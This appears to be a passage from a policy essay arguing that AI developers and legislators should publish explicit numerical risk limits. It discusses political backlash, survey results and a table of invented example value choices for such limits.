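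Political criticism may be what most deters companies from stating numerical limits. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complained that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill "only a few people". A draft that referred to "severe harm" would have been much harder to attack this way.

The same magazine had made a carmaker's figures notorious half a century earlier, with a 1977 exposé of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash. The article used a document in which Ford priced a death at $200,000 and concluded that an $11 improvement per car would cost more than it was worth. Few readers noticed that the document concerned rollovers across the whole American car industry, or that the price came from the government's road safety agency. In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi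 found in experiments that mock jurors were inclined to punish companies more severely for having done a cost-benefit analysis. A company that expects this reaction has a good reason to make the same trade-off without writing it down.

The prospect of political backlash helps explain why companies avoid publishing numerical limits, but it doesn't justify leaving them out, because the people exposed face the same risk whether or not the company has written it down. Part of the backlash also benefits the public, since nobody could have argued about whether 50 deaths was too high a threshold if Anthropic had left the figure out. A regulator could reduce the backlash against each company by requiring all of them to publish their limits in the same form, so that none stood out for being candid.

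Companies may still resist deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. In the survey, private-sector participants were neutral about the idea (−0.08), while the others leaned in favour (0.70). Only about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector, so the difference is suggestive at best. But a company that did this would have to decide what level of risk it accepts, and might then have to make that level public.

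Anyone setting an open limit would have to state more than a probability. The right-hand column below gives invented examples to show how specific these statements could be.

| Value choice | What a company or legislature might declare |
|---|---|
| Which harms count, and at what rate | Deaths, with five serious injuries counted as one death |
| Whose deaths count | Everyone's, equally, in every country |
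| The most risk any one person may face | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Whether large accidents get extra weight | None up to a million deaths, with a separate limit for extinction |
| Whether future people count | Only in the limit for extinction |
| Which risks to add together | The total from all the company's models, whatever its rivals do |
| Which benefits can justify a risk | Only benefits that reach the people exposed |
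| When a safeguard costs too much | Above £25 million per death prevented |
| Which mistakes to guard against | Evaluators must be 95% confident that the risk is below the limit |
| Who chose, and when they will review it | A named body, every two years |

A reader in Malawi could learn from the second row that her death would count as much as an American's. If everyone in the world faced the risk in the third row, about 800 people would be expected to die each year, and she could ask what she was getting in return. She might think several of the answers were wrong, but she would know which ones to dispute and whom to ask. A company could publish its answers now, even if its forecasts are unreliable, because none of the answers requires an estimate of how dangerous any particular model is.
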